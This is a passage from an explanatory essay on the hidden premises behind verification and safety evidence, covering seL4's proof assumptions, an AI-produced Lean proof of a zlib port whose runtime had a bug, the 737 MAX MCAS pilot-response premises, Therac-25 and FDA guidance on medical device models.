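- **Hardware management.** The assembly code manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations correctly, and these don't change what the kernel does.
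- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel properly and leave it in a consistent state.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally. The proof checker can't force them to be complete here.
- **Direct memory access.** Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
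- **Side channels.** The hardware model includes every route by which information could leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this premise.

The proofs also depend on the underlying logic being consistent and on the proof checker having checked them correctly. The developers advise worrying instead about the seven premises, which are "much more likely to cause problems".

On some processors, the seL4 proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the kernel, reports that the proofs extend to the compiled code on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. Verification would therefore catch wrong code of the kind that Yang and colleagues found GCC producing.

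The seL4 developers publish their proof's premises and openly state that the one about side channels is false. Their confidentiality proof covers information stored inside the kernel, but not what a program could learn by measuring how long operations take. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that made such leaks a much more practical threat.

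*Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) illustrates Spectre with a short program that reads item i of a list only after checking that the list has that many items. To save time, a modern processor may guess that the check will succeed and read the item early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Another program can time its own memory accesses to find which parts of the cache changed, and from that infer secret data. Using a hardware model that omits this guessing, a developer could have validly proved that the program affects only the expected parts of the cache, but the conclusion would have been false for real chips.

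Spectre and Meltdown left seL4's proofs of correctness and integrity intact, because those proofs don't rely on the side-channel premise. The confidentiality theorem also remained true, but it became less useful because attackers had better ways to exploit the side channels it left out. Row-hammer, another hardware fault, does threaten correctness. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, but the formal models assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it.

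The kernel's developers can't repair the hardware premise on their own. Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* traced the problem to caches and other shared parts of the chip that processors fail to partition properly. *Time Protection* (2018) describes changes to seL4 that close timing channels with little loss of performance, but only as far as present hardware allows. In *Stop the leaks*, Heiser (2018) argued that the instruction set, the processor's documented interface for programmers, leaves out too much for security. Proving that no information leaks through timing would require a more detailed contract between hardware and software that processor manufacturers would have to honour.

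The seL4 project had already missed a flaw once because its hardware model was incomplete. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, the seL4 team finished a proof that the kernel stops separate groups of programs from passing information to one another. They warned that the proof might miss parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, according to Murray and van Oorschot, Anna Lyons found such a gap on the processor for which the team had verified seL4. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of the processor's state when switching between programs, so one program could have used that state to signal to another.

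The same proof requires customers to turn off device interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work to respond to hardware. A customer who leaves them on can't rely on the theorem as stated, even if leaks through interrupts don't matter for their product. Murray and van Oorschot recommend separating premises like this, which the customer can control, from premises about what attackers can do. They see a moral hazard in premises about attackers, because developers can make a proof succeed simply by assuming a weaker attacker.

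### A program proved by AI agents

AI is now making it easier both to prove software correct and to find bugs in it. The program lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib, written and verified in the proof assistant Lean. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that AI agents produced the proof and describes the program as "formally verified as correct end to end". A programmer then used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help test lean-zip on huge numbers of unusual inputs, and described the outcome in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me).

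The results of testing lean-zip, reproduced in a 2026 post on jmason.ie, resemble those from CompCert. In 105 million runs, lean-zip's own code produced no memory errors. The tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory set aside for a program's data) in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

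Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but that list wouldn't have revealed the overflow in Lean's runtime, because the runtime executes the compiled program and plays no part in the logical derivation. Other verified programs compiled with Lean use the same runtime, so their developers had also been relying on the false premise that it was correct.

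## Written justification of every premise: aircraft software and systems

Nobody obliged the seL4 team to publish the premises of its proofs, but the standard for airborne software requires an aircraft manufacturer to describe and justify in writing every premise of a proof it wants to use as certification evidence. Aviation applies a similar rule to the safety analysis of whole aircraft, and that rule failed in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

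### Three conditions for using a proof

Most developers of airborne software get approval by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. DO-178C sets objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. The more harm a software failure could do, the more objectives apply. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) counts 66 objectives for the most critical software under the previous edition, DO-178B.

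The developer turns the requirements for the whole system into high-level software requirements, then into detailed requirements and an architecture, then into source code, and finally into the executable code that the aircraft runs. At each step the developer checks the output against the input. Traditionally, people did this by reviewing documents, except for the executable code, which they tested.

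DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, and the applicant had to persuade the authority to accept them. Airbus did so for the A380, apparently with difficulty. A committee with members from Airbus, NASA and the aviation authorities then wrote a supplement, DO-333, that lets formal analysis replace some reviews and tests. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by four committee members (Brown, Delseny and colleagues), sets out three conditions from the draft supplement. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify all assumptions, such as those about the target computer and the limits on data ranges.

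Soundness is hard to demonstrate in practice. Joyce, who also served on the committee, asked what evidence of soundness a company should give an authority and found no clear answer in the supplement.

The formal model also has to be conservative, meaning that whatever is true of the model is true of the real system. Joyce's example is a power controller in which input x turns the power on, y can also turn it on, and z turns it off. Suppose an engineer leaves y out to simplify the model. If the power in the model can come on only after x, the engineer can prove that it stays off after z until x arrives, which is false of the real controller. A conservative model without y would have to let the power come on at any time, so the engineer could prove less, but everything proved would be true of the real controller.

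Most proofs are about source code, so the developer also has to show that the proved properties still hold in the executable code. The developer can't just assume that the compiler is correct, although the proofs of some programs in the previous section relied on that assumption. Brown and colleagues expected testing of the executable code to remain mandatory however much a developer proves.

### A justified premise on paper

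NASA commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012. The resulting report, Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, applies three kinds of formal method to a two-channel flight guidance system and concentrates on the evidence an applicant could submit. One case study uses theorem proving, another uses model checking, which explores every behaviour of a model, and the third uses abstract interpretation, which calculates what a program could do without running it on each possible input.

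A premise about data ranges matters most for the last of these methods. Suppose a guidance program stores airspeed in steps of two knots and squares it, and the result has to fit into 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. At 450 knots the stored value is 225, and 225² = 50,625, so the result fits. An invented record for this premise might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | The airspeed input is between 0 and 450 knots. |
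| Use in the proof | Squaring the stored airspeed never causes an overflow. |
| Justification | The unit that supplies the airspeed caps its output at 450 knots. Tests confirmed this, including tests with a broken sensor. |
| Margin | The conclusion holds up to 510 knots (255² = 65,025). |
| Review | Repeat the tests if a different unit supplies the airspeed. |

Even if the aircraft never flies faster than 450 knots, that would be a poor justification for the premise, because the program receives a sensor's reading, and a broken sensor can report any speed. The entry for margin shows a reviewer how wrong the premise can be before the proof stops supporting the conclusion.

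### Code that no requirement mentions

Suppose a programmer accidentally leaves in a routine that dims the cockpit displays when a factory test message arrives. A proof that the autopilot holds its altitude would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover the displays, and tests written from the requirements wouldn't run the routine. But testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed, and this would show that the routine never ran. Unexecuted code means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't run in flight.

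Proofs don't execute code, so a developer who replaces tests with proofs loses this check. A proof covers every case of the requirement it addresses, but, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, it can't guarantee that nobody forgot a requirement. They proposed four substitutes:

- The developer covers each requirement completely and verifies every premise that the analysis needed.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
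- The code contains no unintended dependence of an output on an input.
- Reviewers find any code that can never run or that should stay switched off.

The first substitute requires the developer to verify the premises as well as justify them in writing. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2020) explains that the published supplement has a separate objective, FM-10, which applies when a developer uses formal methods to check executable code against its requirements.

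The substitutes are hard to carry out. According to Joyce, the committee thought it practical to establish a component's coverage by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture of the two. Joyce also doubted that existing formal tools were a practical way to find unintended functions. If they aren't, a developer might have to do almost as much testing as before.

### Premises about the whole aircraft

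DO-178C takes the system requirements as given. If a requirement is that a program push the nose down whenever one sensor gives a high reading, a program that does so reliably can meet every software objective.

Those requirements come from an earlier process, for which the engineering society SAE International publishes guidance. The current edition, ARP4754B, dates from December 2023, and Boeing used its predecessor, ARP4754A, for the 737 MAX. Engineers first list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed. This functional hazard assessment classifies each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure has to be and how rigorously the developer has to work.

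The engineers also need premises about things like the weather, maintenance, other equipment and the crew. Under the guidance, they state each "assumption" explicitly, pass it on to everyone whose work relies on it, and support it with data. They validate it by review, analysis or testing. They also keep records linking each requirement to its source, so that if a premise changes, they can find the requirements that depend on it.

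If an error in a premise could endanger the aircraft, the developer may instead show that the design limits the consequences. For example, if a lift weighs its passengers and does not move when overloaded, its safety no longer depends on the premise that nobody weighs more than 75 kilograms.

### Four seconds to respond

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

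Boeing's safety assessment had the same conditional form as a machine-checked proof: if pilots respond correctly and in time, an MCAS that activates by mistake is only a "major" hazard, one that might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined this reasoning after two crashes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, dated September 2019, lists four premises that Boeing used for all its models:

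- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement of the controls and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Overriding it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by adjusting the stabiliser.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

The numbers came from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for test flights. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities carried out a second investigation, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that manufacturers often allow a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in those four seconds it would move the stabiliser by 1.08 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome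 easily.

That expectation helped keep the hazard rating low. Boeing then had to show only that the supporting systems met the requirements for a "major" hazard. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

Another number made the requirement less strict in a different part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly. Boeing classified an MCAS failure there as "hazardous", so its probability could be at most one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, the assumed probability of flying in that part of the envelope, which allowed the system itself to fail as often as one time in ten thousand. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing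 flight tests and was not a standard part of such calculations.

A third choice was how far out of position to put the stabiliser in a test of the aircraft's handling. Boeing used three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have moved it 0.81 degrees.

### A simulator test without the alarms

Boeing tested its premise about pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and having pilots assess the result. It repeated the assessment after extending MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016, and the rating stayed the same.

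The simulated fault was much simpler than a real one. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to unwanted MCAS activation whatever the cause, so it didn't simulate a faulty sensor. In the real aircraft, the faulty sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off other warnings. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots in the simulator only had to deal with a moving trim wheel, a heavier column and a falling nose.

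The test therefore supported a narrower premise than the one Boeing used. It showed that pilots could handle unwanted MCAS activation when nothing else seemed to be wrong.

### Who reviewed the premise

About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that made certification findings for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and was responsible for five families of airliner. The office initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the 737 MAX certification plans, and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.

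Even a diligent FAA engineer would have struggled to find the premises. The FAA received a summary of the functional hazard assessment too late to influence the design, while important premises stayed in Boeing's internal coordination sheets. The description of MCAS was split across several documents, some of which Boeing failed to update when it extended the system to lower speeds. During certification, a description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for pilots, so the FAA board that assesses training didn't fully know about the system either.

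The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, and it believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It did not condemn delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. The judgement about the design was made in hindsight. The team included people from the FAA, though none who had worked on certifying this aircraft.

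The rules for modified aircraft left another gap. Reviewers had to examine the changed parts of a design and anything those changes affected. MCAS was new and relied on the angle-of-attack sensors, but it didn't alter them, so the old sensors fell outside the review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine anything that can affect the changed parts. But it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they treated the aircraft as a modified 737.

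### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's stick shaker activated during take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down for ten seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabilizer moved 2.7 degrees, two and a half times the movement in the four-second calculation.

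The pilots countered with the switches on their control columns. This worked only temporarily, because MCAS was designed to act again five seconds after the pilots stopped if the sensor reading was still high. After a period with the flaps extended, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few commands, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.

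On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They also countered MCAS several times before the captain switched off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good. The crew landed safely, so pilots could find the right response, but not as quickly as the premise required.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA tried to make the premise true by instructing pilots. On 7 November it ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told crews to switch off the electric trim and leave it off.

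On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds after it stopped. The crew later switched off the electric trim, but the stabiliser was still out of position and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight recorder data suggest that the electric trim was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

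The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The crews of the three flights responded in different ways, none of which matched the premises. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, but its main comparison was a simple one between the crews' actions, as shown by flight recorders, and the responses set out in Boeing's documents.

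The crashes also showed that the premises depended on one another. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the manual wheel for moving the stabiliser becomes harder to turn as speed rises and the stabiliser moves further out of position. Pilots who respond late can therefore need more strength for the next step, which undermines the premise that no exceptional strength is necessary.

### When the reviewer shares the belief

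AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that the pilots in both accidents did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had expected. Boeing had justified its premises by citing FAA guidance, and the FAA had little reason to challenge premises it had suggested itself.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies behind the guidance's response times and found none. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. Under the guidance, test pilots, who know which failure is coming, wait before responding to simulate a surprised pilot's delay. Manufacturers had treated this instruction as a prediction of how airline crews would respond to a failure they weren't expecting.

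An applicant had to give a specific justification for its recognition time only if that time was shorter than the usual one second. It could therefore use one second without specific justification, even for a failure that was unusually hard to recognise.

Evidence against the four-second figure was available before the FAA certified the aircraft in 2017. Several FAA studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Those results might not apply to airline pilots, who have more training, but a NASA study published in 2013 found that active airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance suggested, even when they expected the event.

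In a 2002 joint study cited by the NTSB, the FAA and industry reported that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the ways of determining how people respond to failures needed improvement.

Because Boeing had recorded its premises, the NTSB could identify the failed ones about six months after the second 737 MAX crash. Written justification did little to prevent the crashes, however, because the reason given for each premise led back to a belief the reviewer already held. A reviewer could have asked how slowly a pilot could respond before a "major" hazard became a catastrophic one. Answering that didn't require knowing the true response time, and it would have shown how much the safety assessment depended on the assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds.

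### Changes after the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that Boeing and other manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and change designs, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as expected. It also asked the FAA to develop, and then require, better methods for validating premises about pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that applicants provide validated response times for each failure, based on realistic cockpit conditions.

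The 737 MAX repair made MCAS less dependent on the pilots. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. The new software compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. The FAA also had an independent team of safety, system and flight test experts evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

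Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For significant changes to an airliner, the act calls for safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times, and it requires manufacturers to give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. For a critical design feature, the FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has itself reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour.

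In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, along with guidance to replace a circular from 1988. An advisory group had recommended such changes in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to hurry. The rule has applied to new applications since September 2024. It does not set a pilot response time, so in 2026 that time still depends on other guidance and on what the manufacturer can persuade the FAA to accept.

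The restriction on delegation directly addresses the failure in the 737 MAX case, but an optimistic premise can still help keep a feature below the hazard level at which the FAA has to check that premise. The act's definition of critical features includes those whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. MCAS was rated only "major" in normal flight, partly because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly. The act's disclosure rules partly close this gap by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that operates critical flight controls without a command from the crew, whatever its hazard rating.

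## Evidence graded to risk: models used for medical devices

Boeing could at least cite official guidance for its four-second figure. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, gave no reason for some of the numbers in its safety analysis.

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge overdose. Older machines had hardware interlocks that prevented this, but the manufacturer, AECL, replaced many of them with software checks.

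In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the smaller failures that could cause it. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It also assumed that software does not wear out and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as alpha particles. On this basis AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, and it justified neither figure.

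Nobody could have measured the first of these. If it means one error in 100 billion treatments, a clinic giving one treatment every second would need about 3,000 years to give that many.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six people massive overdoses. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, quickly corrected it and started the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so she pressed the key to continue. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the overdose. An AECL engineer who inspected the machine reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware interlocks prevented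 injuries.

AECL had already blamed a faulty microswitch for an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. It then changed the switches and claimed, based on a calculation, that this had made the machine 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a burn, AECL cited this improvement as evidence that its machine couldn't have caused it, and did not investigate.

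Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found the claimed improvement hard to justify. They concluded that such analyses leave out whatever is difficult to quantify, here software, even though it may affect safety more than everything they include. They also argued that fixing one bug at a time would not make the machine safe, because there is always another bug. In their view, no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe.

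The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached a similar view. In February 1987 it declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the company had made corrections, including a hardware interlock on the turntable. The agency admitted in an internal memo that it could not find every way the software might fail.

AECL's second safety analysis did include software errors. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, AECL used the software's past performance to justify assuming a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every kind of software event, or about one failure in 14 months of continuous running. The sidebar compares this to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. AECL also added interlocks that worked independently of the computer, because a consultant who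 inspected the code couldn't establish high confidence in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy. The interlocks made an error in the assumed failure rate matter much less.

### Safety cases for infusion pumps

The FDA later asked the makers of infusion pumps, another computer-controlled device, to explain their safety reasoning in full. These pumps deliver fluids such as painkillers or insulin to a patient at a controlled rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them. The FDA (2014) explained that manufacturers could have corrected many of the underlying design problems through better checks during development.

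In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance asking pump manufacturers for a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It tried the approach with companies before issuing the final version in December 2014. Most pumps reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The safety case became the recommended way to organise that evidence.

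Under the FDA guidance, a manufacturer argues that it has dealt with the causes of delivery errors, the wrong medication, contamination, and injuries such as burns or air bubbles in the blood. The agency lists dozens of possible causes, and many arise from false premises about how people will use the pump. Somebody may hang it too far above the patient, so that the drug flows in by gravity. Users may see so many warnings that they ignore them, or bypass dose limits that don't suit the treatment. Pets or vermin may damage the pump at home. A proof that the motor always delivers the programmed dose would not rule out any of these causes.

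A proof can still form part of a safety case, because the FDA accepts deterministic arguments as well as probabilistic and qualitative ones. The manufacturer has to explain any "assumptions" the argument introduces and justify its criteria for success. For example, if a company claims that its pump is safe because an alarm sounds within 30 seconds of a blockage, it should explain why 30 seconds is soon enough.

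The FDA doesn't publish the safety cases it receives, but its advice suggests that some were hard to navigate or left reviewers unsure whether anything was missing. The agency recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, and a table or similar record linking every hazard to a control that the manufacturer has tested. It also asks companies that use their own format to add a summary to guide reviewers.

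FDA reviewers also compare a safety case's arguments with reports of problems from pumps already in use. These reports are a useful check because a company that writes its own safety case can easily collect only the evidence that supports it. If a manufacturer assumes that nurses will notice a quiet alarm, a reviewer who has read a hundred reports of missed alarms doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's test.

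### A reference pump with a checked model

FDA scientists also worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania on a pump that lets patients give themselves doses of painkiller. The FDA supplied a generic model of the pump's software and generic safety requirements. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (2011), by Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, describes how the team translated the model into timed automata, which are diagrams of a system's states with clocks that control when it can move between them. The team then used a model checker to look for violations of the safety requirements.

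A natural requirement for such a pump is that it gives no second dose when a patient presses the button again too soon. A model checker can try every timing of the button presses, including ones that no tester would think of. But the check assumes that the pump's clock keeps the same time as the model's, and that the motor stops when the software signals it to.

The team generated code from the checked model and added more code to connect it to a real pump's hardware. They then tested whether the result behaved as the model did. The code linking the proved part to the outside world had no proof, as in the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied.

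A manufacturer can't get a pump approved just by pointing to this work, since its own hardware and software will differ. But outsiders can read and criticise the requirements and the model, which they can't do with a confidential safety case.

### How much evidence a model needs

Device makers often submit computer models as evidence, for instance to show how an implant bends or how much it heats up in a scanner. These models contain many premises about materials, loads and human bodies. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much evidence such a model needs. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on that standard and applies to models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not to standalone machine learning.

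Both documents are about whether there is enough evidence to trust a model for a particular context of use, not whether the model is good in general. The context of use is the question the model is used to answer and the role of that answer in a decision. The more harm a wrong answer could do, the stronger the evidence has to be.

Exponent's *FDA Issues Final Guidance For In Silico Device Model Credibility* (2024) lists nine steps in the FDA's procedure. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024), a presentation by FDA scientist Pathmanathan, gives the example of a device that could break from metal fatigue. Suppose the device is a stent, a metal mesh tube that holds an artery open. The artery squeezes and releases it with every heartbeat, roughly 380 million times in ten years. The figures below are invented.

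1. The company states the question of interest: can the stent withstand the worst radial loading it is likely to meet without breaking from fatigue? The question has to be about the device rather than the model, and Pathmanathan warns that "Is the device safe?" would be too broad.
2. It defines the context of use. The stent comes in twelve sizes. The model calculates how much the metal in each one stretches if the artery's diameter changes by 5% with every heartbeat, and picks out the size under the greatest strain. The company will then test only that size in a fatigue machine.
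3. It assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. A broken stent could seriously injure a patient, so the consequence is high. The influence is medium because the company will also test one size physically.
4. It identifies its evidence. It will check the software against problems with known answers, repeat the calculation with a finer grid, and compare the predicted strains with measurements on stents squeezed in a laboratory. It will also explain its choice of equations and input values.
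5. It sets credibility goals. For example, the predicted strain must be within 10% of the measured strain in the smallest, largest and most heavily strained sizes.
6. It asks whether the evidence would be good enough if it met every goal. If not, it should change the plan before spending money on it.
7. It carries out the tests. The largest error is 8%.
8. It checks the results against the goals and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The model predicts a strain of 0.25% in the worst size, or 0.275% after adding the full 10% allowance for error. The metal can survive 0.4%.
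9. It writes a report for the FDA.

The company can also calculate how far the change in diameter could exceed the assumed 5% before the stent would fail. If strain rises in proportion to the change in diameter, the limit is 5% × 0.4/0.275, or about 7.3%. A reviewer can compare this limit with scans of real arteries.

In step 5, the standard divides credibility into 13 factors, such as numerical error, the choice of test samples and the relevance of the tests to the context of use. For each factor, the company picks a level of rigour to match the risk. When it compares predictions with measurements, for instance, it might look at two graphs side by side. For a riskier use, it would calculate the differences and include the uncertainty in both sets of numbers.

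The relevance factor matters most for premises about the patient. In the laboratory, a machine squeezes the stent by a known amount, so the comparison tests the equations but not the claims that a living artery changes diameter by 5% and that only radial loading matters. A stent near the knee also bends and twists when the patient walks, and a model that omits those movements could still match every laboratory measurement.

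A reviewer could also challenge the influence rating in step 3. The company called it medium because a physical test would back up the model, but the company used the model to choose which stent to test. If the model picked the wrong size, the fatigue test would accurately show that a sturdy stent survived, and nobody would test the weak one. The reviewer could ask the company to test a second size chosen without the model. Neither ASME nor the FDA gives a formula for model risk, so these points remain matters of judgement.

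### Virtual patients in place of animals

The best-known case of a regulator accepting a model in place of experiments came ten years before V&V 40. It involved the "artificial pancreas", a device for people with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin from outside the body. The device links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through an algorithm that sets the dose. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so developers had to test their algorithms on animals before trying them on people. Animal trials were slow and expensive, and an animal's response to insulin only roughly predicts a person's.

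Boris Kovatchev and Marc Breton at the University of Virginia (UVA) worked with Chiara Dalla Man and Claudio Cobelli at the University of Padova to build a simulator instead. Its equations follow glucose and insulin through the body after a meal. The underlying model was based on detailed measurements of 204 people without diabetes, and the developers adapted it to type 1 diabetes. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009) describes the complete system, which contained 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), along with simulated sensor errors and insulin pumps.

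The developers compared the simulator with three kinds of clinical data. They checked whether the drop in blood sugar from one unit of insulin spanned a realistic range across the virtual patients. They also tried to reproduce glucose recordings from children with diabetes, and from adults in whom researchers had induced mildly low blood sugar. In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms.

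In V&V 40's terms, the context of use was narrow. A good result in the simulator could justify starting a supervised human trial, in which doctors could step in if a patient's blood sugar fell, but not selling the product. The simulator also only had to be as informative as the animal experiments it replaced, a much lower standard than predicting every patient's response.

The simulator's first version was weakest at low blood sugar, where mistakes are most dangerous. Later clinical studies showed that insulin's effect on glucose uptake grows disproportionately once blood sugar falls below a certain level, which the first version didn't represent properly. It also left out glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Dalla Man and colleagues submitted a new version to the FDA in 2013 and described it in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014). The new version included both effects,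 used a better method for generating virtual patients, and reproduced episodes of low blood sugar more accurately.

The 2013 version still treated a patient's insulin sensitivity as constant throughout the day, although it varies and many patients' blood sugar rises towards dawn. An algorithm might therefore do well at every simulated meal but give a real patient the wrong dose at breakfast. Visentin and colleagues added these daily changes in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), using data from people with type 1 diabetes. As the title indicates, they regarded the earlier versions as valid only for single meals.

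A company testing its algorithm didn't choose the virtual patients, so it couldn't leave out the difficult ones. But it could adjust the algorithm until it worked on those 300 patients and then present the result as a test. That result would lack the independence that De Millo and colleagues thought a proof needs.

### Judging a model apart from the product

The FDA has since created formal ways to approve a tool for several companies to use. Under its programme for medical device development tools, the developer of a computer model, a laboratory test or a patient questionnaire submits it with a stated context of use and supporting evidence. If the FDA qualifies the tool, device makers can use it in that context without proving again that it is suitable. They still have to show that their own product and question fall within that context. For drugs, the agency has similar programmes for tools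 such as biomarkers and for newer technologies.

Reviewing the tool separately from the product weakens the incentive to choose convenient premises. A university that builds a simulator gains little if a given insulin pump passes. A company can still submit a tool that suits its own products, but the FDA can examine it without pressure to approve a waiting product. Later users also have their own reasons to look for faults.

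The disadvantage is that one false premise can affect many products. Five companies building their own diabetes simulators would probably not all have made the same mistake about low blood sugar, but companies that use the same simulator share its mistakes. A qualified model therefore needs closer scrutiny than a model for a single device, and somebody has to revise it as evidence accumulates, as the UVA and Padova teams did.

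### AI models in drug applications

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar procedure for AI in a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft covers AI models whose output helps to show that a drug is safe, effective or of good quality, but not AI that companies use to discover drugs or write paperwork. The procedure has seven steps, and the first three (question of interest, context of use and model risk) follow V&V 40.

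The draft works through those three steps for two imaginary drugs:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
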